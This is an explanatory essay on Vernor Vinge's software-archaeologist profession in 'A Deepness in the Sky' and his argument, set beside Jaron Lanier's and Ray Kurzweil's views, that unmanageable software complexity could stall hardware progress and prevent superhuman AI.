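# Vernor Vinge's programmer-archaeologists and the argument that software complexity could hold back AI

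## What is a programmer-archaeologist?

A programmer-archaeologist is a specialist who searches through very old software, works out what it does and adapts it to new uses. Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and science-fiction writer, invented the profession for his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999). In the novel, people have lived among the stars for thousands of years but still depend on programs written before the first of them left Earth, and they have never managed to build an artificial intelligence. Vinge himself expected otherwise, and is best known for predicting that superhuman AI would probably arrive within a few decades. But he also asked how that prediction could fail, and his recurring answer was that people might never learn to write the software such a machine would need.

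Vinge came from Waukesha, Wisconsin, and published his first story in 1965. He was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University, where he also taught computer science, until he retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. His novella *True Names* (1981) depicted hackers with secret identities in a shared online world three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer* became famous for something similar. *A Deepness in the Sky* won the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction. Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

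Vinge called the arrival of superhuman AI the Singularity. He meant the point at which technology produces minds that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, after which nobody living before it can foresee events. He was using the word by 1983, in a magazine piece, and set out the idea in full in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). There he reasoned that progress would speed up once minds greater than ours were driving it, and that those minds would go on to make still greater ones in even less time. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he said that what lies beyond it is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

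Vinge based those dates largely on hardware. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though the name is often used loosely for the growth of computing power in general. Thirty years of doubling at that rate is an increase by a factor of about 33,000. Software accumulates without following any comparable curve, and much of what runs on a new machine is legacy code, which is old software that is still in use and that newer software depends on. A bank may redesign its website every few years and still settle accounts with a program whose writers retired long ago. *A Deepness in the Sky* extends this situation several thousand years into the future.

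### Pham Nuwen learns to program

Vinge's programmer-archaeologists belong to the Qeng Ho, a people of interstellar traders. Nothing in their universe travels faster than light, so voyages last decades and crews spend most of that time frozen in "coldsleep". Pham Nuwen joins them as a boy from Canberra, a planet that has fallen back to medieval life, and in a flashback he spends years learning his trade aboard the *Reprise*. The blogger Kartik Agaram transcribed the key passage in *Software archeology in a mature programming environment* (2014).

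Pham first compares the ship's network to the rubbish heap behind his father's castle, where a creek had exposed the crushed remains of flying machines from the planet's early colonial days, ten metres down. The network is much worse, because it holds programs written five thousand years earlier, when all of humanity still lived on Earth. Unlike the wrecked machines, the programs still work, and many of the oldest are running somewhere underneath the system that keeps the crew alive. Pham finds this wonderful, but Sura, one of the traders who teach him and later his wife, finds it horrifying.

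Beneath every interface that a ship's crew sees are layers of supporting code, some of which programmers designed for very different situations. A program that was correct for one ship may rest on an assumption that is false on another, and the error may cause no trouble until that assumption matters. Such mismatches sometimes kill people, and in Vinge's future the most common accidents in space come from "ancient, misused programs finally getting their revenge".

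Like most young programmers, Pham says, "We should rewrite it all." Sura replies that people have done it. Bret, another crewmate, corrects her, saying they have only tried. He explains that Pham and a thousand friends would need about a century, or roughly 100,000 person-years, to reproduce even the top levels of the fleet's code. He adds that the new system would have inconsistencies of its own and would still not be consistent with all the applications that somebody might need now and then.

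Bret's second objection is the one that matters, because it applies however much work a rewrite takes. A rewrite would replace faults that people have had centuries to discover with faults that nobody knows about yet, and it would cut the fleet off from every old program written for the old system. The amount of work is a weaker objection. If the work could be divided neatly, ten thousand programmers could do 100,000 person-years of it in ten years. That is a lot for one trading fleet but not very much for a rich planet, and better tools would reduce the work.

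Sura calls this a "mature programming environment". It requires that hardware has reached its final limit and that programmers have had several centuries to write code. The result is "far more significant code than can be rationalized", meaning more than anyone could put in order. Vinge does not explain why hardware must stop improving first, but presumably it is because new machines give people a reason to throw old programs away.

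Sura says a programmer in such a place can understand the general layering and know how to look for the odd tool that might help. She is doing this herself. The ship is short of the working fluid that cools the coldsleep coffins, and there was none for sale on Canberra. The obvious remedy is to move the coffins close to the aft hull and let them radiate their heat straight into space, but the *Reprise* lacks the proper equipment for this. So Sura has searched the old software and found a temperature-maintenance package that somebody hacked together five hundred years earlier, when they had the same trouble after a war at a place called Torma. It is "almost precisely" what the ship needs.

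The scene shows some decline, but it also shows the archive's value. The Qeng Ho have kept so much code for so long that almost any program they want already exists, and Sura gets in four days what might otherwise have taken much longer. The scarce skill is now finding a program, rather than writing one, and then judging whether a near match will run the coffins without overheating them. In his 2007 talk, Vinge cheerfully described the book as one in which archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" are the people who matter most in the long run.

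### The clock that starts on the wrong day

The best-known detail in the passage is how the Qeng Ho keep time. They count in seconds because days and years differ from planet to planet. A kilosecond is about 17 minutes, and a megasecond is about eleven and a half days. Clocks on fast-moving ships run at different rates, so keeping one count across a fleet takes very complicated corrections. These corrections are all built on a small program that only counts seconds.

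The traders seem at first to count time from the moment a human first set foot on the Moon. Looking more closely, Pham finds that they count from about fifteen million seconds later, when the clock of one of humanity's first operating systems starts. Vinge does not name the system, but it is plainly Unix, whose descendants run most servers and phones today. Unix systems count time in seconds from midnight, Universal Time, at the start of 1 January 1970.

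Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon at 02:56 Universal Time on 21 July 1969. The Unix zero came 163 days and 21 hours (about 14.2 million seconds) later, so Vinge's "about fifteen million" is roughly ten days too long.

In the story, some programmers on Earth picked 1970 as a convenient starting date, not as the beginning of history. Other people wrote software that relied on it, and five thousand years later nobody can change the date because all the software built on top assumes it. By then, most users believe a nobler explanation for the date. Their error is harmless because a fixed offset causes no problems. But a calendar is one of the most visible parts of software, and if the traders can be wrong about where their own clock starts, they can be wrong about much else in the layers beneath it.

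### What old code does to the plot

The main story takes place long afterwards. A Qeng Ho fleet reaches the OnOff star, which goes dark for 215 years out of every 250 and whose one planet is home to intelligent spider-like creatures. A second human fleet arrives almost at once, carrying the Emergents, whose society has recently recovered from a dark age. The Emergents invite the traders to a banquet, infect them with a virus, and then attack. They win, but the fighting damages both fleets so badly that the survivors have to live together for decades while they wait for the planet's inhabitants to develop the industry that could repair the ships. Among the defeated is Pham Nuwen, who is posing as a boastful old man named Pham Trinli.

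Pham uses legacy code against the Emergents. The Qeng Ho own localizers, tiny networked devices that each carry a simple processor, some sensors and a short-range radio. The makers hid functions in the localizers' software, and Pham, one of the few people alive who know about them, uses them to get round the Emergents' security. Alan Brown (2017), in *Science Fiction with Something for Everyone*, describes him as knowing about powers "embedded deep in the software code" of the Qeng Ho systems. The Emergents are good engineers and could in principle have found the same functions. But they rebuilt their civilisation by listening to the public part of the traders' broadcasts, as one character remarks in the publisher's online extract, *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky* (2023). When nobody can read a system in full, even a competent newcomer cannot know what the manual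 leaves out.

The Emergents have their own advantage, Focus, which also comes from the limits of software. Early in the book, in the same extract, two young traders clean bacterial filters by hand because the job involves judgement calls that defeat the best automation. Elsewhere a trader who has not heard of Focus dismisses the idea that the Emergents could be keeping slaves, arguing that technical work falls apart without the workers' wholehearted cooperation. Focus secures that cooperation with a virus that settles in the brain. Technicians use a device rather like a medical scanner to make the virus release chemicals at chosen spots until the victim cares only about a single speciality. The Emergents then use the Focused as what Brown calls "another layer of their automated systems". Once Focused, Trixia Bonsol, a linguist from the trading fleet, translates the Spiders' language, which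 no computer in this universe can do.

Pham loathes the Emergents, but Focus tempts him. He has spent his life trying to build an interstellar civilisation that lasts. Everywhere he has been, planets reach the highest level that technology allows, use up all their reserves staying there, and collapse. The novelist Jo Walton (2011), in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, describes these societies as having no flexibility left and nowhere to go. Better automation might have got them through their crises, but automation stopped improving long ago. Focus offers unlimited judgement and obsessive care on demand, which makes an empire seem possible. Ezr Vinh, Pham's young fellow conspirator, confronts him with what this would mean for the people who were Focused, and Pham gives up the plan.

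### Two reasons why there is no AI

The characters call the technologies they lack the "Failed Dreams", according to Walton (2011) in *A Finite Future*. Her essays always list artificial intelligence and faster-than-light travel, while one adds nanotechnology and another adds really good life extension. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, uses the name "Age of Failed Dreams" and adds immortality to the list. Neither phrase appears in the two chapters that the publisher put online, and Walton was writing after Vinge had used the longer one in his 2007 talk. Her essays are therefore decent evidence that the expression comes from the novel, but they do not settle its exact wording there.

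Alex Groce, a software researcher at Oregon State University, gives an engineer's explanation of why the dreams failed in his review of the book. He writes that its plot relies on the hypothesis that Fred Brooks's essay "No Silver Bullet" is correct, "with a vengeance". Brooks had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, and in 1986 he argued that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided programming into accidental work, which is getting a design into a form that the machine will run, and essential work, which is deciding exactly what the program must do in every case and how all the parts fit together. Tools can reduce the accidental work. If it takes up a share *a* of the total, then eliminating it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*), which reaches ten only if *a* is at least nine-tenths. Brooks did not believe it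 was nearly that high.

Brooks was writing about a single decade and expected steady, modest progress, but Vinge's programmers have had millennia. Groce notes that the standard remedies, such as mathematical proofs about programs and automatic error-finding tools, have evidently "striven in vain". He finds this easy to believe after Heartbleed, a hole in a widely used encryption library, and "goto fail", a stray line in Apple's code that switched off a security check. Both came to light in 2014, in code a few years old, and he asks the reader to imagine centuries of such code. In his reading, AI is the one silver bullet that Vinge thinks plausible, but people would have to manage the complexity before they could build the AI they need to manage it. Groce also mentions computer scientists who call the setting unrealistic because they believe an existing tool is the real silver bullet.

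Vinge's comments when the book came out support Groce. In the Salon interview *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, he called the book a look at the universe "if the technological optimists are not right", where very large software problems have no solution. He also thought software complexity was the main obstacle to intelligent computers in real life.

*A Deepness in the Sky* has a companion novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which the galaxy consists of concentric Zones of Thought that limit what minds and machines can do. Walton describes them in Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008). Intelligence is impossible in the Unthinking Depths around the core. Next comes the Slow Zone, which includes Earth and the whole of Pham's story. Minds there cannot surpass human intelligence, and nothing travels faster than light. AI and faster-than-light travel work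 in the regions beyond it, and godlike intelligences live in the outermost zone. Nobody in *A Deepness in the Sky* knows about the Zones. At the end, Pham plans to look for the secret of the OnOff star at the centre of the galaxy, and Walton reads the happy ending as a tragedy because that is exactly the wrong direction.

So AI failed both because people could not master software and because it cannot exist in that part of space. These explanations fit together well enough as fiction, since the Zone is the cause and its inhabitants encounter it as unmanageable software. In a 1999 interview with the libertarian newsletter Prometheus, Vinge said that the book's universe was pessimistic because it lay in the Slow Zone, and that Pham's head kept hitting the ceiling.

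As an argument about the real world, however, the novel is much weaker. Even if Pham's thousand friends had finished their rewrite flawlessly, there would still be no superhuman AI, because Vinge had ruled it out in another book seven years earlier. Walton points out that he believed in the Singularity so firmly that he had to prevent it in his fiction before he could write about recognisable people in spaceships. Thousands of years of failure in a world set up this way cannot count as evidence that complexity defeats programmers.

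One commenter under Walton's 2008 essay argued that because Earth is in the Slow Zone, Vinge must have thought a universe without a Singularity was compatible with everything we know. Another replied that the real galaxy has no Zones, and that Vinge never explains why AI would be impossible in it. The reply is right, and the Zones are an odd explanation even within the novel, because human brains work perfectly well in the Slow Zone. Matter there can evidently think at a human level, and the Emergents exploit this. A limit on intelligence would explain why nobody has built a machine cleverer than Pham, but not why nobody has built one that can clean a filter or translate a language. Bad software is still the better explanation for that gap.

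The novel's passages about old code hardly depend on the Zones, because under any physics programs outlive the conditions their programmers assumed, and rewriting them introduces new faults. The novel carefully depicts how people might live if large software problems stayed unsolved. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* lists the book as an illustration of a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever" and separately gives his reasons for taking that scenario seriously.

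## How could software keep superhuman AI from arriving?

Vinge at first focused mostly on brains, not software, when he asked in his 1993 essay what symptoms people should expect to see if the Singularity were never going to happen. He mentioned the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that running a program is not enough to understand anything, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that human thought relies on physical processes no computer can reproduce. He then described an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker. Few of the participants gave much weight to Searle's or Penrose's arguments, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. The majority expected machines to catch up in ten to forty years. A few suspected that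 single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been too weak by a factor of ten billion.

If hardware doubles in power every two years, it becomes a thousand times more powerful in about 20 years and ten billion times more powerful in about 66. So even the most pessimistic estimate at the workshop only moves the date to the late 2050s, provided that hardware keeps improving. But Vinge suggested that in this case hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work". He seems to mean that each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and that designers eventually get stuck without machine intelligence to help them. People would end up with some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

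Vinge wrote little about software in the essay. He expected that writing a mind would be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would not arrive until there was hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He thought this would delay them rather than prevent them. He also remarked in passing that the computer systems of 1993 would probably break under their own complexity if the people running them could not ask each other for help on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

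In February 1995, Vinge was still thinking mainly about hardware growth. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, describes a talk that month in which Vinge conceded that exponential growth in any one technology levels off and sometimes collapses, but expected computing to keep growing for another three decades as new technologies replaced old ones. By 1999, when he discussed *A Deepness in the Sky* with Salon, he saw software complexity as the main obstacle to superhuman AI, and in 2005 he built a scenario around it.

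### Legacy software forever

Vinge (2005) presented the scenario that April at the annual conference of USENIX, an association of people who build and run computer systems. He advised his audience to work out several credible projections of the future and watch for the symptoms of each, rather than trust any single projection, however sophisticated. He offered four, three of them based on what can happen to an exponential curve. The machines stop if the growth of hardware ends in collapse, the Singularity follows if it continues for long enough, and "Legacy Software Forever" results if it flattens out.

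Vinge wrote that the flattening could happen because hardware designers might run out of inventiveness, or because programmers might find "they can't manage complexity above a certain limit". The second possibility is the software argument.

Vinge did not explain in his notes why such a limit should exist, but programmers will recognise one reason. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and a program with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Programmers deal with this by isolating the parts, so that each depends on very little of the rest. The isolation is never perfect, though, and the faults that get through are the hardest to find. It is therefore plausible that large programs take more work per part than small ones, but this does not prove that there is a size beyond which nobody can build them.

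### Murphy's counterpoint

Vinge then gave the idea a formula, which he called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the joke that anything that can go wrong will. Let *H* be the effectiveness of the hardware, counting its speed, bandwidth and memory, and let *S* be the greatest effectiveness that any software running on it can have. Then

*S* = *k* log *H*

where *k* is a constant. Suppose hardware is a million times as powerful as some early baseline, and then improves until it is a billion times as powerful. Using logarithms to base ten and setting *k* to 1, *S* goes from 6 to 9. Hardware has become a thousand times better and the best possible software has improved by half. To double *S* from 6 to 12, hardware would have to reach a trillion times the baseline.

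The figure of one half depends on the choice of baseline. If hardware had gone from ten times the baseline to ten thousand times, which is also a thousandfold improvement, *S* would have gone from 1 to 4. A thousandfold improvement always adds 3 to *S*, because every doubling of *H* adds the same amount. If hardware doubles every two years, the best software improves at a constant rate, about three units every 20 years in this example, for as long as the doubling lasts.

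So under the formula alone, progress is slow but doesn't stop. If superhuman AI needed an *S* of 12, and *S* stood at 6, it would arrive after about 40 more years of Moore's law. That would have disappointed anyone expecting it by 2030, but it is far less than the thousands of years in the novel.

Vinge gave no unit or measurements for "effectiveness", and how serious an obstacle a logarithmic law is depends on the scale. Computer chess researchers found that, over a wide range, each doubling of a program's speed added a roughly similar number of rating points. This is the kind of relation Vinge had in mind, and it was enough to take IBM's Deep Blue past the world champion in 1997. A fixed gain per doubling is a serious obstacle only if the goal is very far off or the doublings stop.

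Vinge's argument required the hardware doublings to stop, and he suggested two ways bad software could stop them. At USENIX he said only that the software problems would "ultimately" make research in physics and materials science flounder, and that the hardware trends would then level out. In another talk that September, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) added a second way when he listed, as one of the symptoms, that demand for hardware would fail to keep up with Moore's law. He combined the two in 2007.

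### How bad software stops the hardware

He did so in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, given in San Francisco in February 2007 to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the next ten thousand years. The starting point is that people never work out how to "do the software". From there, Vinge described a chain of consequences:

1. Projects that try to exploit the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failure and the sponsors walk away. Attempts at total automation go especially badly. Human air traffic controllers occasionally run aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.
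2. Demand for more advanced hardware falls, because nobody can use it properly.
3. Manufacturers slow down their schedules for improving it. Moore's law fails, even though there may be no physical barrier in sight.
4. Basic research in materials science stagnates, partly because the researchers no longer get new generations of computers to work with.
5. Strong AI, meaning a machine with general intelligence, does not come. Neither do inventions that would depend on something like it, such as nanotechnology that could assemble almost anything from molecules. By this time most people are not surprised.

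Vinge called the early years of this period the Age of Failed Dreams. According to the foundation's summary, he said enormous software projects had already failed this way at the FBI, at the US tax authority and in air traffic control.

The links in the chain are also symptoms, and Vinge listed others. Programs would become more bloated and deliver less in return. Programming would remain a branch of engineering, whereas in his USENIX talk he had expected the approach of the Singularity to bring "the end of software engineering". There would be very large databases without the software to exploit them, and wonderful audio-visual entertainment with "nothing transcendental" about it. He also cited Edelson's law, a half-serious rule he attributed to Steve Edelson, under which the number of important insights that nobody is having grows exponentially.

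Vinge thought that simple, highly regular structures such as memory would be the last hardware to stagnate. One member of the USENIX audience, writing in OSNews' *USENIX 2005 Unix in Southern California Day Three* (2005), pictured a laptop much like his own with a memory card containing everything ever written, and found the idea "both intriguing and depressing".

The chain is ingenious, but its second link is weak. A government that abandons a computer system after spending a billion dollars has generally bought the computers already, and it usually tries again. Most buyers of hardware have nothing to do with such projects. Bad software can also raise demand for hardware, since a bloated program needs a faster machine to do the same work. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a sceptic about AI, had complained in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that software grows slower and more bloated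 until it is "using up all available resources". When people have to replace a computer because it can't run the new version of a word processor, they keep Moore's law going. Vinge's own list of symptoms included bloat, but bloat would reduce demand only once customers decided that the new version was not worth having, which might take a long time.

Entertainment is also a difficulty for the argument. If films and games become extraordinarily good, people must be buying the hardware that runs them, and that income can sustain chip makers while the automation projects fail. The exception for regular structures could matter even more. An AI that relied on repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times over a very large store of data would need the kind of hardware that Vinge expected to improve the longest.

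The third link in the argument is stronger. A new generation of chips requires very expensive factories, and no company will build them without customers. But in his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance in automation was so compelling that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Years after the Long Now talk, he told Richard Marshall in an interview that, assuming the Singularity was possible at all, only nuclear war or something equally destructive could stop or slow progress in computing. These claims can be reconciled with the Age of Failed Dreams, because better hardware gives no advantage to people who cannot use it. The argument therefore requires software to fail almost everywhere, since even a few important customers who kept getting good value from faster machines would keep the manufacturers at work.

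Vinge claimed only that the lack of new computers would be part of the problem in materials science. Researchers can make up for slow computers by buying more of them, at least for work that divides up well, and many discoveries in the field come from laboratory experiments. AI developers can also buy more computers. Once chips stop improving, *H* can still grow as long as somebody is willing to pay for more chips, but a thousandfold increase then requires spending more on hardware and electricity instead of waiting for better chips.

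The last link in the argument depends on an AI being the same kind of program as an air traffic control or tax system, only much larger. Those systems are hard to build because they must deal correctly with a vast number of particular cases that somebody has to write down. A civilisation that cannot finish a tax system will certainly not finish a mind that has to be built the same way, but its failure is much weaker evidence if a mind is some other kind of program. Vinge's phrase "do the software" covers both possibilities, and he did not choose between them in the talk.

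### Which comes first, the hardware limit or the bad software?

In *A Deepness in the Sky*, hardware reaches its final limit first and code piles up afterwards, whereas in the 2007 talk, bad software stops hardware from improving. In the USENIX talk, Vinge allowed for either cause and described the novel neutrally as taking place thousands of years after "hardware/software equilibrium".

Unlike a limit set by physics, which is permanent, a halt in hardware progress caused by weak demand lasts only until somebody finds a better way of writing software. Customers would then want faster machines again, and manufacturers could go back to making them. The Age of Failed Dreams can last only if everyone keeps failing to find that better way, including people with plenty of time and a strong incentive.

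The two accounts can be reconciled if software stalled hardware progress in the twenty-first century and engineers then slowly reached the physical limit over the next thousand years. Sura, looking back from much later, would see only the limit. Vinge never wrote this explanation down. The novel also has the Zones of Thought to hold progress back, which he described in a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke as a "gimmick" that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". He had no such device for the real world, so he needed an economic mechanism.

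Vinge is skeptical about rewriting old software in both the talks and the novel. At USENIX he imagined programmers sighing with relief that they would at last have time "to do things right", though he suspected they were naive. In 2007 he suggested that people might use the pause to go back over a century of "really crummy software" and redo it cleanly, but added "(Yeah, right.)". He expected programming to become, even more than it already was, a choice between software archaeology and reinventing the wheel.

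### Three futures without a Singularity

The rest of the Long Now talk was about what happens to humanity afterwards. Vinge drew graphs covering about 50,000 years into both the past and the future, plotting the power of the largest single machines or plants against population. So far the line has climbed from under a hundred thousand people, each with 0.3 kilowatts, to billions of people and power plants of 13 gigawatts. He sketched three ways it might continue.

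In A Return to MADness, environmental stress drives nations back to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War policy under which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. Deterrence fails one "bad afternoon", and the survivors return to Stone Age conditions and gradually die out.

In the Golden Age, the hopeful alternative, population falls peacefully to about three billion, education and communication make people wiser, and many live for centuries in good health. The slowdown is almost welcome, because people have thousands of years to catch up on the insights they missed while everything was moving too fast. Some of that work would presumably be archaeology, done at a leisurely pace.

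In Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario, catastrophes repeatedly cause civilisation to collapse, and it recovers each time. Vinge found this much more plausible than The Golden Age, and he named his own novel among the few books that had considered such cycles. Software archaeologists matter most in this future because, after each collapse, they can recover tools that would take far longer to reinvent. He admitted that we know almost nothing about how severe the collapses would be or how long the recoveries would take, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as a safeguard.

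These futures depend little on software in particular. If the Singularity failed to arrive for good, people would face the same wars and natural disasters whether it was prevented by bad programs or by unexpectedly powerful neurons. The software argument adds a reason why they would still have roughly the technology of the early twenty-first century.

### How likely did Vinge think it was?

Vinge thought software was unlikely to keep superhuman AI from arriving. In the notes for his 2007 talk, he warned anyone who came across them out of context that he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He discussed the alternatives because the talk was part of a series on long-term thinking, and nobody can plan for a world beyond human understanding. He therefore had to suppose that the Singularity would not happen.

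Vinge gave his clearest ranking of what might prevent the Singularity in a 2007 interview with Reason magazine, *Superhuman Imagination*. He put physical disasters first, with nuclear war between states at the top of that category. He ranked second, as "less likely in my opinion", the possibility that "we simply never figure out how to connect the parts", however powerful the hardware. He thought that most thoughtful scepticism took this form. He considered it less likely still that people had badly underestimated the brain, a possibility that had been prominent in his 1993 essay. That essay had not included disasters among the ways the Singularity might fail, and he later told Marshall that he regretted the omission.

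Vinge never attached probabilities to any of this. Because the Age of Failed Dreams is non-catastrophic, at least at first, his remarks imply that he thought it less likely than both the Singularity and disaster. They are consistent with a probability of one in four or one in fifty.

Vinge also kept his window of 2005 to 2030. The novelist Bruce Sterling had made fun of it in an earlier lecture in the same series, because 2005 was nearly here and the world was still intelligible; the Long Now Foundation (2004) describes the lecture. Vinge told Reason that he was happy to stand by the first date, and Vinge (2010) repeated the whole window at a conference on applied AI. In his Long Now talk, he joked about the window passing without a Singularity, imagining elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking plaintively where it was.

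In the 2010 talk he also said that one of the strongest arguments for expecting the Singularity was the range of projects that might lead to it, a point he had made more briefly in 1993. Besides AI, he listed closer links between people and computers, the combination of humanity with its networks, and vast numbers of tiny connected devices that might together become intelligent. Hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on these things, many without knowing they were part of anything larger. This is a good reply to someone who thinks one approach to AI will fail, but a weaker reply to the software argument, because all four paths need very large amounts of software and a general limit on the complexity that programmers can manage would obstruct every one of them. Biological improvement of the human brain, which Vinge included in 1993 but left off the 2010 list, is the path most likely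 to escape that limit.

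## Did Jaron Lanier and other sceptics make the same argument?

Jaron Lanier, who helped found the field of virtual reality, agreed with Vinge about software but with very little else Vinge believed about AI. Edge published Lanier's "One Half a Manifesto" in November 2000, a year after *A Deepness in the Sky* came out and more than four years before Vinge's USENIX talk. Lanier didn't mention Vinge in the essay. He attacked colleagues he called "cybernetic totalists", especially the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people within a few decades because hardware was improving exponentially. Lanier thought they had confused the ideal computers of theory with the ones people actually use, which crash for reasons that people can't always discover.

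### Software that breaks before it bends

Lanier's case rests on brittleness, the tendency of software to fail outright after a small change or an unexpected input. He explained it best in his 2006 Cato Unbound essay, *The Gory Antigora*, by comparing programs with DNA. A small change in an animal's DNA usually has little or no effect, so evolution can improve the animal bit by bit, whereas a small change in a program often causes a crash that gives the programmer little idea of what would have worked. Eric Raymond, a leading advocate of open-source software, objected in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* that a single mutation can be disastrous too, and that biology looks robust only because most of the victims die unseen in the womb. Lanier did make nature sound gentler than it is, but healthy people typically carry dozens of new mutations, and very few programs would survive dozens of random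 edits.

Brittleness leads to legacy code and lock-in. If changing a piece of software is likely to break something, programmers leave it alone and build on top of it, and each new layer makes it harder to change later. Lanier's example is the computer file. Until the mid-1980s some influential designers wanted to do without files, but Unix, Windows and the Macintosh all adopted them. He finds it easier to imagine physicists giving up the photon in a hundred years than programmers giving up the file in a thousand. He had hated Unix since the 1970s and was appalled to see it come back as Linux. Vinge's traders, who still count seconds from the Unix zero, live with the same kind of lock-in.

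In the manifesto on Edge, Lanier says that larger programs tend to contain more legacy code and take more effort to deal with subtle mismatches between pieces written for different purposes. Programmers could plan ahead to make their successors' work easier, but that takes time, and Moore's law keeps shortening the interval between versions. Overheads also tend to grow faster than the size of the problem. For example, if a program has to compare every record with every other, doubling the number of records roughly quadruples the work.

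Lanier illustrated this with a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later, on a laptop with far more speed and storage, he had to leave it running overnight. One reason was that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections that read them, which limited how much a faster processor could help. Lanier put Moore's law at a doubling every year and a half, or roughly a hundredfold over the decade, and the bigger job had used up all of that gain. But the example has little to do with brittleness, because nothing broke, and Lanier was presumably indexing far more material.

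Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to get round all this with a program that improves itself. Even if they were stuck with Linux, they could run a neural network on it (a program that adjusts its own numerical settings as it learns from examples) and wait for Moore's law to make the network clever enough to rewrite the operating system. Lanier replied that in every known case, a layer that changes quickly can't change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers in 2000 could quickly write a new Java applet, a small program inside a web page, but it would look much like all the others. A few examples don't establish a law, though, and AI developers later got remarkable results from neural networks running on Linux without rewriting Linux first.

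Lanier admits that he does not know whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or whether the difficulty is "intrinsic to the nature of software itself". He says that if Kurzweil and the others have any credibility at all, no question about the future of humanity matters more. The question is close to Brooks's division of programming into accidental and essential work, but the answer has larger consequences here. A machine that made fewer errors could escape a problem caused by human error, but if the difficulty is intrinsic, a superhuman AI would also find its own code hard to improve. Vinge's argument concerns only the first such machine, whose software people would have to write. Lanier supports the intrinsic view with what he acknowledges is a metaphor. Evolution has had billions of years to produce a faster method and is still slow.

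### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulties in one's own work. He denied that complex software has to be brittle. He pointed out that programs were already landing aircraft and monitoring patients in critical care, and said he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software. But Lanier had said that software can't be both reliable and easy to modify, except approximately and at great expense. Landing software fits that description fairly well, because manufacturers spend enormous sums testing it and are reluctant to change it. The example does show that people can pay to make software less brittle, which matters if somebody wants an AI badly enough to do so.

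Kurzweil answered the complaint that computers seemed to get slower by inviting Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old one. Users keep asking for more functions, which use up the added speed. He also compared prices. In 1985, a speech-recognition program cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training. In 2001, one cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, handled continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. Vocabulary per dollar had improved 10,000-fold in 16 years. But some of that improvement must have come from faster computers, and software gets cheaper when it sells to more people, so the figure is weaker evidence of progress in programming than it seems.

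Kurzweil separately estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, because his own teams of three or four people could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. Hardware price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, was doubling about every year. At those rates, over thirty years software productivity would grow by a factor of 32 and hardware price-performance by a factor of about a billion.

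This concedes a good deal to Lanier, but it is much more hopeful than Murphy's counterpoint. At Kurzweil's rates, software improves as the sixth root of hardware, whereas in Vinge's formula it improves as the logarithm. If hardware starts at a million times the baseline, Vinge's *S* is 6. A billionfold improvement in hardware over thirty years raises *S* to 15, so the best software becomes two and a half times better by Vinge's formula, compared with 32 times better at Kurzweil's rates. After another thirty years, it is four times better than at the start by Vinge's formula and 1,024 times better at Kurzweil's rates.

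Kurzweil was talking about how much a programmer gets done, while Vinge was talking about how good a program can get. Programmers could therefore become steadily more productive and still reach a limit on the quality of their programs. Neither man had much data, since Kurzweil was relying on memories of his own projects and Vinge was half joking.

Kurzweil's best reply drew on his work in pattern recognition and did not depend on any rate of growth. The usual methods in that field, including neural networks, organise themselves instead of following written rules. He said such methods can make a system more complex without the brittleness of "explicitly programmed logical systems", and often behave in ways their designers could not predict. He didn't regard them as an easy short cut, and expected researchers to get much of the design by studying the brain. But if he was right, a fairly simple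 program could learn something very complicated, and the amount of code people can keep in order would not limit intelligence.

### Help desks or stalled hardware

Vinge expected superhuman AI to arrive, but Lanier thought AI rested on "an intellectual mistake", which he traced to the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing had proposed that if a judge cannot tell a computer from a person by exchanging messages with both, we should accept the computer as intelligent. Lanier pointed out that the judge might also fail to tell them apart because the person had become more stupid. He said Americans borrow money they don't need in order to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculate for them. He concluded that AI was better understood as a belief system than as a technology.

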